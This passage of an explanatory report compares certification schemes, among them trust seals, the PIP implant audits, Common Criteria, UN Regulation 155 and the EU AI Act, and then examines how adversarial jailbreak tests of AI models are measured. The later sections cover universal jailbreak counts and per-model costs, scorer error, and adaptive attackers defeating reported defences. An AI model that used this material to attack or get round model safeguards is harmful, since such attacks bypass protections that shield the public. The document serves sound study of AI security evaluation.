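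Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant after Edelman accounted for popularity and type of site. A smaller difference remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the test. The apparent advantage of BBBOnLine is much less certain because it depends on only three untrustworthy sites. It was not statistically significant, and the estimate was in the opposite direction among sites with forms or downloads.

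#### How bad sites come to hold the seal

Edelman explains the TRUSTe result by adverse selection, which happens when one side of a deal knows something important that the other does not, and the offer attracts mainly the people or firms the other side most wants to avoid. The classic example is the used-car market, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not. Buyers therefore offer an average price, which owners of bad cars accept more readily than owners of good ones.

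With trust seals, the process might work as follows (the amounts are invented):

1. A seal costs $5,000 a year. A well-known, honest shop already has its customers' trust and would earn only $3,000 more with the seal, so it does not apply.
2. A site that makes its money from spyware has to reassure visitors before they will install anything. It would earn $20,000 more with the seal, so it applies.
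3. The certifier relies mainly on the applicants' descriptions of themselves and accepts the site.
4. Many other sites make the same calculation, and the group with the seal ends up containing a larger share of bad sites than the web as a whole.

Under Bayes' rule, which Edelman also uses, the TRUSTe seal was slight evidence that a site was untrustworthy, because 0.17% of trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.

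Visitors who learned this would ignore the seal, sites would stop paying for it, and the scheme would collapse. Edelman suggests that it survived because some visitors learn slowly and judge the seal by its earlier, better members. Old membership lists fit this account. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by the later test, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. This comparison assumes that sites had not changed their behaviour in the meantime.

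#### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, arguing that SiteAdvisor tended to rate sites too harshly and was not an authority on privacy. It reported that 12% of applicants failed to get certified and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also said that, of the four sites Edelman named as examples, one had never held the seal and was on the membership list by mistake, and two others had left the programme.

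The criticism about the mistake on the list is fair, but one site cannot account for the difference. Harsh ratings would raise the share of bad sites in both groups, so they explain the result only if SiteAdvisor was harsher on sites with the seal. The objection about privacy is stronger. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict how many emails a site sent or whether its downloads contained adware, so a site could follow the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. But visitors who took the seal as a general sign of safety would have been misled. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this in the paper.

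The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the annual recertifications it had promised. The settlement included a payment of $200,000 (FTC, 2015).

#### Who gains from an AI certificate

A strict check can prevent adverse selection if bad applicants fail it or have to spend much more than good ones to pass. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local branch and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. It issued only 631 privacy certificates, built up a backlog of applications, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

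An ISO/IEC 42001 audit should exclude a vendor that has no working management system. But audit time depends mainly on headcount, so a vendor with a fragile chatbot pays about as much for the audit as a vendor of the same size with a robust one. The vendor with the fragile chatbot may also have more to gain from the certificate if its product would do badly in a public test. The certificate is therefore evidence of a robust chatbot only to the extent that well-managed vendors build more robust chatbots.

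### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. Before it could sell them, European law required an independent firm, called a notified body, to audit its quality system and examine the implants' design. PIP appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that many implants contained a different silicone gel from the one in the approved design. About 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than 18,000 had them removed, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

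TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants inspected. These facts come from the case of Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

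#### The ruling in Schmitt

Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what medical device law required of a notified body. In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, the EU court ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

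The court reasoned that notified bodies need some discretion because the law requires them to be independent and have scientific expertise. If that discretion were unlimited, they could ignore signs of a defective device, and their duty to withdraw unjustified certificates would be "a dead letter". The court also held that the purpose of notified bodies' work is to protect the people who use the devices, but that national law determines when those people can claim compensation.

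In June 2017 the German court rejected Schmitt's claim, as DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reports.

#### The French rulings

A French commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland and its French subsidiary liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared them in 2015, but France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) found both companies at fault for their surveillance of PIP's quality system during a specific period, and awarded patients provisional sums of €3,000 or €6,000.

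The decisive evidence was that PIP's gel purchases did not match the number of implants it made. If each implant needs 250 grams of gel, for example, a company that makes 80,000 implants must buy at least 20 tonnes. In February 2021, the court in Aix-en-Provence, now ruling against TÜV Rheinland in a case involving more than 13,000 women, pointed to this "obvious discrepancy", according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

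The Cour de cassation confirmed this reasoning on 25 May 2023. According to the official summary of *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), PIP bought too little approved gel for its output, and in 2004 it bought none. The auditors had access to the accounts that showed this. They had also found serious, recurring problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, but played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certification. The court held that the purchases and the recurring problems justified an unannounced visit. It also criticised the subsidiary for becoming increasingly close to PIP.

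The Cour de cassation partly overturned the Paris judgment because it dated the duty to make unannounced visits only from September 2006, although the warning signs were older. In *Arrêt n° 299* (2023), issued the same day, the court criticised another appeal ruling for dating TÜV Rheinland's failures too early. That ruling had counted them from April 2001, even though the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004.

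Compensation has continued to grow. A court in Aix-en-Provence awarded thirteen victims an average of €16,555 each (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two more Cour de cassation judgments, from January and June 2024, which again hold that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced or evidence-based inspections.

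#### Applying the gel check to AI

PIP is one case of fraud, so it cannot show how often audits fail. Also, the duties in *Schmitt* come from European law on medical devices, which does not govern certification to ISO/IEC 42001. But an AI auditor could make a check like the one that would have exposed PIP, and would not need to attack a model to do it. If the chatbot vendor's deployment log lists 24 releases in a year and its files contain attack-test reports for only 15 of them, the auditor has good reason to ask why there are no reports for the other nine.

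A closer parallel to the substituted gel would be a vendor that tested one model and gave its customers another. The number of reports would then match the number of releases, so counting them would not reveal the substitution. The auditor would have to compare the checksums of the tested and deployed weights, preferably on a day the vendor did not choose.

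## Product certification and its treatment of attackers

EN 50291, the European standard for home carbon monoxide alarms, requires an alarm to sound within three minutes at 300 parts per million and after 60 to 90 minutes at 50 parts per million. An alarm that sounds after ten minutes at the lower concentration therefore fails. A manufacturer must meet these limits to have its alarm certified, whereas a chatbot vendor seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sets its own limits.

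EN 50291, the standard for household carbon monoxide alarms, can ignore attackers, but certification schemes for firewalls, smart cards and cars have to account for them. The EU's AI Act applies a similar approach to some AI systems.

### How a product scheme works

A certification scheme is the set of rules for certifying one kind of product. ISO/IEC 17065 contains the requirements for the firms that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17067 gives guidance to whoever designs the scheme. ISO (2013) divides the work into six functions, which for the alarm might go as follows:

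1. **Selection.** The certifier identifies the requirements in EN 50291 and decides which alarms to take as samples.
2. **Determination.** A laboratory tests the samples. The certifier may also inspect them or study the design.
3. **Review.** The certifier checks that the evidence is adequate and that the alarms meet the requirements.
4. **Decision.** It grants or refuses certification.
5. **Attestation.** It issues a certificate and may license the manufacturer to print a mark on the alarms.
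6. **Surveillance.** It repeats some of these checks to keep the certificate valid.

Not every scheme includes surveillance. ISO (2025), the draft of a second edition of ISO/IEC 17067, lists these examples:

| Type | Checks after the first certificate |
|---|---|
| 1a | None; later units are outside the certificate |
| 1b | None; the certificate covers one batch |
| 2 | Tests of samples from the market |
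| 3 | Tests of samples from the factory, and assessment of production |
| 4 | Tests of samples from the factory, the market or both, and assessment of production |
| 5 | As type 4, with an audit of the management system as an addition or alternative to assessing production |
| 6 | For services and processes: management-system audits and assessment of the service or process |

Samples from the market show whether transport or storage has damaged the alarms, but by then customers already own the faulty ones. Samples from the factory allow earlier correction but miss anything that happens later. In mid-2026, ISO's catalogue listed the second edition as a final draft awaiting approval.

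ISO (2012) describes some product schemes that combine an audit of the manufacturer's quality system with tests of samples, and others that consist of a single round of tests. The 2025 draft keeps management-system requirements separate from product requirements, even when one scheme covers both. In its example, a certifier audits a company's environmental management system against requirements that do not apply to the product, while the company itself declares how much recycled material the product contains. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could supply the management-system part of a type 5 scheme for chatbots, but someone would still have to write the product requirements and test the chatbots against them.

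Surveillance has to work differently for software because every copy of version 4.2 of the chatbot is the same. A certifier would learn no more from testing ten copies than from testing one. It would have to test a sample of the messages that people might send, and test again whenever the vendor changed the version.

### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product. A certification body, often a government agency, checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

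Suppose a company wants a certificate for a firewall, a device that controls traffic between a private network and the internet. The company writes a document called a security target, which sets out:

- the product, down to the model and software version;
- the configuration, for example with remote administration switched off;
- the threats it has to counter, such as an outsider who tries to log in as an administrator;
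- assumptions about its surroundings, such as a locked room and trustworthy administrators;
- the security functions it provides and how deeply the laboratory will examine them.

A customer who switches remote administration on is no longer using the product that the laboratory evaluated.

A company could make its security target easier to meet by leaving out threats that are hard to counter. The Common Criteria limit this in two ways. Governments and industry groups write protection profiles, which are shared templates for a class of product, so that competing firewalls face the same requirements. Certification bodies also normally publish the security target, so a buyer can see what the company left out.

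The evaluators study the design, repeat some of the developer's tests and run their own. They also examine evidence of the developer's processes, including how it tracks versions and delivers the product. From the third of the seven evaluation assurance levels (EAL1 to EAL7) upward, this evidence also covers the security of the development site.

#### Grading the attacker

Evaluators then look for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them. The evaluation methodology that accompanies the standard grades each attack by what it demands of the attacker. Suppose an evaluator finds a way to obtain the firewall administrator's password:

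| Factor | What this attack needs | Points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to one month | 4 | 0–19 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 | 0–8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Documents shared only under a confidentiality agreement | 3 | 0–11 |
| Access to the product | Moderately difficult | 4 | 0–10 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | 0–9 |
| **Total** | | **17** | |

The cheapest attack that works determines the result:

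| Points for the cheapest working attack | The product resists attackers with | Highest level of vulnerability analysis passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | No rating | None |
| 10–13 | Basic attack potential | 2 |
| 14–19 | Enhanced-basic | 3 |
| 20–24 | Moderate | 4 |
| 25 or more | High | 5 |

If the 17-point attack is the lowest-scoring one, the firewall passes at level 3, which EAL4 requires, and fails at level 4, which EAL5 requires. The certifier can therefore issue an EAL4 certificate while knowing the attack works. The methodology calls such a flaw a residual vulnerability, meaning a real flaw that only an attacker stronger than the stated one could exploit.

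This is a limited version of claim 4. As far as a competent laboratory could establish by a certain date, version 7.2 of the firewall resists the listed threats from attackers with enhanced-basic potential when it is configured as described and used in the assumed environment. The certificate does not give the probability of a successful attack, and the points depend on the evaluators' judgement.

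The date matters because publishing an attack makes it easier to repeat. If someone posts a program that carries out the 17-point attack automatically, the next attacker needs no expertise, no confidential documents and less than a day. The attack then scores only the four points for access, and the firewall would fail at every level even though nobody has changed it.

Buyers can also misread a high assurance level. In 2002 Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000. The certificate was based on a protection profile that assumed a well-managed, non-hostile community of users and covered only inadvertent or casual attempts to break in. The profile also assumed that any connected systems were under the same management. The following year the Blaster worm spread over the internet to computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. A hostile internet was outside the certificate's assumptions,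 so the worm did not contradict it, but a customer who had read only "EAL4" would not have known that.

#### When the product changes

A Common Criteria certificate applies only to the evaluated version. If a firewall company releases version 7.3 to fix a flaw in the certified version, a customer can either keep the flawed version or install an uncertified one.

The company can narrow this gap by writing an analysis of what it changed and which earlier evidence the change affects. If the certification body agrees that the effect on security is minor, it adds the new version to the certificate's records. A major change requires a new evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse results for the unchanged parts. The company can sell version 7.3 without taking either step, unless a customer or regulator insists on a certified version.

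Confirming that a change is minor does not update the vulnerability analysis. A laboratory has to reassess the product to find out whether it resists attacks discovered since the evaluation, even if the product is unchanged. Certificates generally expire after five years.

### UN Regulation 155

Cars now contain many networked computers, and an attacker who reaches one of them over the internet might be able to interfere with the brakes or steering. UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, sets cybersecurity rules for vehicles in the countries that apply it. The EU has required all new cars to comply since July 2024.

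The regulation has separate requirements for the manufacturer and the vehicle. The manufacturer needs a certificate of compliance for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes for finding, assessing and treating cyber risks during development, production and use. An approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses those processes. The certificate lasts at most three years.

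The manufacturer must then obtain approval for each vehicle type. It must identify the critical parts of that type, assess the risks to them, protect against those risks and test whether the protection works. An annex to the regulation lists threats to consider, such as false messages to the vehicle, tampering with software updates and theft of cryptographic keys. The authority or technical service also tests a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. It tests a sample of them, focusing on the highest risks.

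The management-system certificate supports claims 1 and 2. Type approval adds a limited form of claim 3, because someone outside the company has tested some of the measures on an actual vehicle. It does not support claim 4 the way Common Criteria do, because the annex names kinds of attack but the regulation sets no minimum level of attacker skill, time or equipment that the vehicle must withstand. ISO/SAE 21434, a vehicle cybersecurity standard that many manufacturers follow, includes a method for scoring attacks that borrows from Common Criteria, but it lets the manufacturer decide what score is acceptable.

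Porsche's experience shows that a company-wide management-system certificate is not enough when a vehicle type does not itself qualify. In 2024 Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU because the older design did not meet the cybersecurity rules and upgrading it would have cost too much. It continued to sell other models.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year, including on whether its protective measures still work. It must also notify the authority of changes to a vehicle type that affect its cybersecurity, and the authority decides whether further tests are needed. If the manufacturer loses its management-system certificate, the authority can withdraw approvals that depended on it. These requirements address new attacks more directly than a surveillance audit under ISO/IEC 42001, which need not consider any particular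 model.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for products apply to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or identifying people by their faces. Others are part of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, which already have EU safety rules.

A customer-service chatbot would normally be neither, so its buyer could not rely on these rules. If the vendor sold a version that ranked job applicants, the rules would apply to that version.

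#### Articles 15 and 17

Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system itself to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must be resilient to errors and faults, and to outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must take measures against data poisoning, attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to make the model err. Prompt injection fits this last description, though the article does not name it.

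The article does not define "appropriate" with a number, but the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect. A company that buys the applicant-ranking system should therefore receive a version of claim 3.

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, incident reports and other matters. The provider must also state how often tests are to be run before, during and after development. Article 15 would still apply to a system that was easy to attack despite these procedures.

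#### Who checks the system

Conformity assessment under the Act can follow either of two annexes. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation and declares that the AI system complies. Under Annex VII, a notified body does the assessment.

Most uses in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, follow Annex VI, so the buyer of the applicant-ranking system would see a CE mark and a declaration of conformity that rested entirely on the vendor's own assessment. Providers of biometric systems can choose Annex VI only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements; otherwise they must use Annex VII.

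Annex VII gives a notified body more power than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has. The notified body can obtain the training and test data, ask for further tests and, if other methods are insufficient, get access to the model. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests of its own. In the PIP case, by contrast, the certifier never had the implants inspected. After issuing the certificate, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically and can test the AI system again. But it could accept the provider's tests, and the Act does not specify how strong an attacker the tests must simulate.

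High-risk systems in Annex I products follow the procedures in the laws for those products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that the assessment must cover the requirements for the system and the provider's quality management system. Notified bodies designated under those product laws may also assess AI if they have shown the relevant competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Applications must specify the types of AI they cover, and the new list of codes has separate entries for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as AI agents. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors do not distinguish between these types.

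The same law makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for testing and assessing certain high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, where the Act requires third-party assessment. Biometric systems are the main example. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, although the provider pays that body directly. The provider cannot choose a lenient assessor, as the plants in Gujarat could under the usual system.

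A substantial modification after the system goes on sale requires a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if it is unplanned and either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Providers of systems that continue to learn can avoid a new assessment for certain changes by describing them in advance. A vendor that replaced the model under its applicant-ranking system would probably need a new assessment, but a small change to the system prompt would be harder to classify.

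#### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised European body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities assume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they have reason to think otherwise (the "presumption of conformity"). ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001 for organisations worldwide, independently of the AI Act, and the Commission has not cited it.

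ISO/IEC 42001 also differs from Article 17 in substance. BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with existing standards and found that ISO/IEC 42001 has no counterpart to its requirements for a regulatory compliance strategy, reports of serious incidents under the Act, or communication with authorities and notified bodies. Article 17's design and verification requirements apply to each AI system, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for processes and lets the organisation select its controls. BSI sells certification and has an interest in customers buying several standards, but the text of ISO/IEC 42001 supports the comparison. For example, the standard's controls include a plan for telling users about incidents but not the Act's deadlines for telling regulators.

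EN 18286, a standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, fills these gaps. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith describes the draft, prEN 18286, as specifically designed to cover Article 17. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector.

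Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July and that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. The standard was late. The Commission had first asked for AI Act standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard published so far, with the others still in development.

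EN 18286 is a management-system standard, so conformity to it supports claims 1 and 2. Official descriptions differ on how far the presumption extends. In its request for standards, the European Commission describes a presumption covering Articles 9 to 15, but not Article 17. European Parliament Research refers more broadly to requirements and obligations. Under either description, EN 18286 gives no presumption that a system meets Article 15, so the robustness of the applicant-ranking system would need separate evidence.

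The missing standards also affect the choice of assessment. Manufacturers of some Annex I products may assess conformity without a third party only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements on the system. They cannot yet meet that condition through harmonised standards, because the only one so far is on another subject.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements, provides a further route for cybersecurity. Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that satisfies the relevant conditions of that law is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This route does not cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness. The first European standard to support the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First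 European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

#### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for providers of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because the standards were late. Systems already on sale on those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

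One new rule about behaviour has applied since 2 December 2026. The Act prohibits companies from supplying AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies if generating such material is the system's purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must take foreseeable misuse into account, including attempts to get around them.

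This prohibition resembles claim 4 more closely than Article 15 does. It specifies the forbidden output and roughly limits the attacker to someone who does not significantly modify the system, but it sets no acceptable failure rate and comes with no certificate. A provider finds out whether its safeguards were adequate when an authority investigates.

### What would be hard to copy for a general-purpose model

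A general-purpose model is one that people can use or adapt for many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A product scheme for such a model would lack a complete specification. EN 50291 specifies the correct response to a concentration of gas, but nobody can list the correct response to every request a model might receive. Many of the answers depend on context. An explanation of how a poison works may be right for a medical student and wrong for someone planning a murder, even though the two may write the same message.

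A narrow requirement is easier to specify. "The chatbot never shows one customer another customer's record" leaves little to interpret, and a laboratory could test it. A certificate for that property would be useful to the buyer in our example, but it would not show that the model refuses to help with fraud.

The product's boundary would also be hard to define under Common Criteria, because the developer of a general-purpose model does not know what instructions, tools and data each customer will add. A certificate for the model in one configuration would provide little evidence about a chatbot that can issue refunds. The procedure for minor changes tends to fail after retraining, because the developer cannot provide a list of changes comparable to the firewall company's 40 altered lines of code in the login function.

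The scale for grading attackers would also suit chatbots poorly. Anyone can open an account, no special equipment is needed, and attackers can learn enough from public information, so three of the five factors would usually score zero, leaving only time and expertise. An attack that took an expert two weeks would score 6 + 2 = 8 points, too few for even the lowest rating. One that took the expert a month would score 6 + 4 = 10, just enough. The chatbot would pass only if the laboratory found no attack scoring below 10, and its score would fall to zero if anyone published a message that worked.

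The points also rest on the assumption that an attack either works or fails. A message that succeeds once in 200 attempts falls between the two, even though software could send it 200 times in a few minutes. Tests of language models usually report success rates, which the next section examines.

UN Regulation 155 depends on products changing slowly enough for an authority to approve each type. A car type may stay on sale for years, while Anthropic released seven models within a year. The authority can also check that a car has a documented safeguard, such as a component that rejects unsigned updates. It could check a chatbot's filters and access controls in the same way, but not a model's learned tendency to refuse.

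The AI Act's conformity rules depend on a system's intended purpose, which determines whether it is high-risk and what its tests should cover. A general-purpose model has too many possible purposes for this approach. The Act regulates these models in a separate chapter, which requires developers of the most capable ones to do adversarial testing but does not require a conformity assessment before release. As of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not asked for harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

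Certifiers could avoid some of these difficulties by assessing a deployed product that has a limited task instead of the underlying model. Some new AI-specific schemes attempt this.

### The regimes compared

The table's last column gives the strongest claims each regime can support when the assessors do their work properly. "Named kinds" means the rules list types of attack but don't specify how much skill or time the attacker has.

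| Regime | What is examined | Evidence | Attacker | Version | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product scheme, type 5 | A product and its production | Tests of samples, with production checks or audits | None, unless the product requirements include one | The certified type, under surveillance | 2 and 3 |
| Common Criteria | A product in a stated configuration | Design review, tests, attempted attacks | Listed threats, with graded skill, time, knowledge, access and equipment | The evaluated version | 3 and a bounded 4 |
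| UN Regulation 155, manufacturer | Cybersecurity management system | Assessment of processes | Whatever the processes identify | None; lasts up to three years | 1 and 2 |
| UN Regulation 155, vehicle | A vehicle type | Risk assessment, manufacturer's tests, some tests by the authority | Named kinds | The approved type, with notified changes | A limited 3 |
| AI Act, Annex VI | A high-risk system and its provider's quality system | The provider's own assessment | Named kinds | The documented system, until a substantial modification | 1 to 3, on the provider's word |
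| AI Act, Annex VII | The same | Audit, document review and, where needed, tests by a notified body | Named kinds | The assessed system, with changes reviewed | 1 to 3 |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management system | Procedures and records | None of its own; Article 15 covers attacks | None | 1 and 2 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Interviews, observation, records | Whatever the organisation chooses | None | 1 and 2 |

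## What adversarial tests of AI models measure

Chatbots have no published limits like those for carbon monoxide alarms, so someone who tests one against attackers has to decide what counts as a failure, what kind of attacker to imitate and when to stop. These decisions can affect the result as much as the chatbot's behaviour does.

### The parts of a test

In July 2026, the non-profit research group FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), an unusually detailed test of how easily attackers could get leading models to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

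The researchers tested each model through its developer's API, which lets other software send messages to the model. The tests therefore covered the model and any filters the developer runs on the API, but not the instructions, tools and customer records that a company adds when it builds a product on the model. The researchers mostly used high settings for reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers, because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to attack successfully.

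The researchers defined the forbidden behaviour as giving useful help with any of 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains (radiological and nuclear requests counted as one). Outside experts reviewed the more technical half of the list. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same information often has legitimate uses. A buyer worried about leaked customer records would learn little from a test based on these requests.

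The simulated attacker had 1,500 prepared attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random from known components, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. None of the attacks changed in response to the model's answers.

Models look much safer when tested without such attacks. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had a safety score of 91.59% on standard benchmarks and 54.26% under attack. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.06% to 41.17%. Higher safety scores are better, unlike attack success rates.

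FAR.AI would have needed more than two million conversations to try every attack with every request on four models, so it tested in three rounds. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If the attack worked on at least half of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, on all 72. The researchers counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's requests. An attack that worked on 53 of the 72 did not count, so a model with no universal jailbreaks may still have given some forbidden help.

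Three automated scorers judged whether each answer was compliant, relevant and detailed enough to be harmful. People on the FAR.AI team also labelled 600 answers by hand, and the automated scorers agreed with them on 89% of these. The scorers missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If those error rates held for another set of answers, the measured success rate would be:

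measured rate = 0.764 × true rate + 0.023 × (1 − true rate)

Scoring errors would make a true success rate of 50% appear as about 39%, and a true rate of zero appear as 2.3%. A very low reported rate may therefore consist largely of failed attacks wrongly scored as successes, unless someone has read and checked the responses counted as successes.

Testers also have to choose how to measure the attacker's effort. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) describe two models that each face up to ten attempts. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100% within ten attempts, although the second took ten times as much work. The researchers propose counting the computation an attack uses, since one attempt with a sophisticated method can require far more computation than one with a simple method.

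Their results also show that the choice of attack can determine whether safety training appears to help or do harm. They compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had received extra safety training. Within ten steps, one attack method succeeded against 98% of the forbidden requests on the original and 75% on the safety-trained version. With another method, the success rate rose from 36% on the original to 67% on the safety-trained version.

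### No successes in 1,000 attempts

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to extract another customer's record from the chatbot, and all of them fail. The measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

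*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If the true rate were above 0.3%, more than 95% of such tests would have had at least one success. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts, a shortcut known as the rule of three, gives nearly the same limit on the rate.

Now suppose the rate really is 0.3% and an attacker also makes 1,000 attempts. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

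A test that finds no failures therefore cannot rule out that an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers would almost certainly break the chatbot. The true rate may be far below the limit, but the test does not establish that. The table shows how the limit falls as the test gets longer, and how an attacker would fare against a chatbot whose true rate is exactly at the limit.

| Attempts in the test, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Attacker's chance with 100 tries | Attacker's chance with 1,000 tries |
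|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 0.1% | 1% |

The example of claim 4 was that an attacker working for a week has less than a 1% chance of extracting another customer's record. If that attacker could make 1,000 attempts in that time, the vendor would need about 300,000 attempts without a success to support the claim by testing alone. Automated attacks make a test of that size possible, but the attempts would have to be independent.

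Attempts are often not independent. If the 1,000 attempts consist of ten ideas, each in 100 slightly different wordings, and all wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the test contains only ten independent attempts, and the upper limit is 26%, not 0.3%. Timm and colleagues correct for a related problem in one of their cost estimates by counting ten variations on one successful attack as fewer than ten separate weaknesses.

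### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers also differ from those in the calculation because they learn from failure. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by 0.01 percentage points. The attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once within about 244 attempts. Without learning, reaching the same chance would take about 30,000 attempts.

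A recent contest shows that attempts by real people are far from independent. The security start-up Gray Swan pays people to attack anonymous AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages in its contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, and that 2.8% of them succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

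If every message had the same 2.8% chance, someone who sent 100 messages would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. But only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some participants were probably much more skilled than others, some must have reused whatever had worked, and some of those who never succeeded may have given up after a few messages. The average rate therefore overstates the danger from a casual user and understates it for an expert.

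Tests of defences also become less reliable when attackers adapt. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others in 2025 on 12 defences whose developers had reported almost no successful attacks. When attackers designed their methods around each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. The earlier tests may have been accurate for the attacks they used, but they were a poor guide to how each defence would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

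### A hundredfold spread in cost

FAR.AI's results separate the four newest models into two that it could not break and two that it could break cheaply.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
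| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

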